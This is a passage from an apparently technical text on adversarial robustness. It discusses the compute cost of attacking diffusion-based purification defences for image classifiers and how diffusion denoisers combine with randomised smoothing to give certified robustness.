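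*Keep It Real* (2025) reports running times for attacks on diffusion purifiers. One attempt, on 100 images at 8/255, took about 2,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a network that imitates the purifier for BPDA. A later attack succeeded against a weaker version with only nine diffusion steps. Of 64 images classified correctly before the attack, nine (14.1%) were still classified correctly after 100 steps of PGD. This took two days on two A100 GPUs, or about 1.5 GPU-hours per image.

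Some defenders, including the inventors of PixelDefend, have counted the extra computation an attack needs as a strength of their defence, but Athalye and colleagues do not accept a slower attack as a gain in robustness. The computation is also a greater burden for evaluators than for attackers. Someone trying to get one picture past a filter can manage 1.5 GPU-hours, or even the 25 needed if attack time is proportional to the number of diffusion steps and the defence uses 150. At that rate, testing 5,000 images, as RobustBench does, would take 125,000 GPU-hours. The defender has to run the diffusion model on every image, attacked or not, and Nie and colleagues concede that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use.

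### Denoising before a smoothing vote

The robustness certificate from randomised smoothing does not depend on which attacks have been tried. It holds for any underlying classifier, so that classifier can be a diffusion denoiser followed by an ordinary network. The denoiser cleans each noisy copy of the image, the network labels it, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

The noise fits the diffusion model after a change of scale. Dividing DiffPure's first equation by √α gives

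$$\frac{x(t^*)}{\sqrt{\alpha}}=x+\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;z$$

which is the original image plus plain Gaussian noise, exactly what smoothing uses. For a smoothing noise level of 0.25, the matching t* is about 0.145, almost the same as the 0.15 that Nie and colleagues chose for ImageNet. A denoiser makes it possible to use an existing classifier instead of training one for each noise level, and the certified ImageNet classifiers of Sun and colleagues and of Hedayatnia and colleagues both rely on diffusion denoising.

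The number of denoising steps matters even more here, because a certificate usually takes 100,000 noisy copies of the image. At 150 steps per copy, one photograph would need 15 million passes through the diffusion model. Estimating each clean image directly in a single step reduces the total to 100,000 passes.

Denoising can enlarge the certified radius by making more of the noisy copies agree, but the number of copies still limits that radius to well below the L2 norm of a 4/255 change to every pixel value. The roughly 40% accuracy of diffusion purification at 4/255 is therefore uncertified and depends entirely on the strength of the attacks used to test it.
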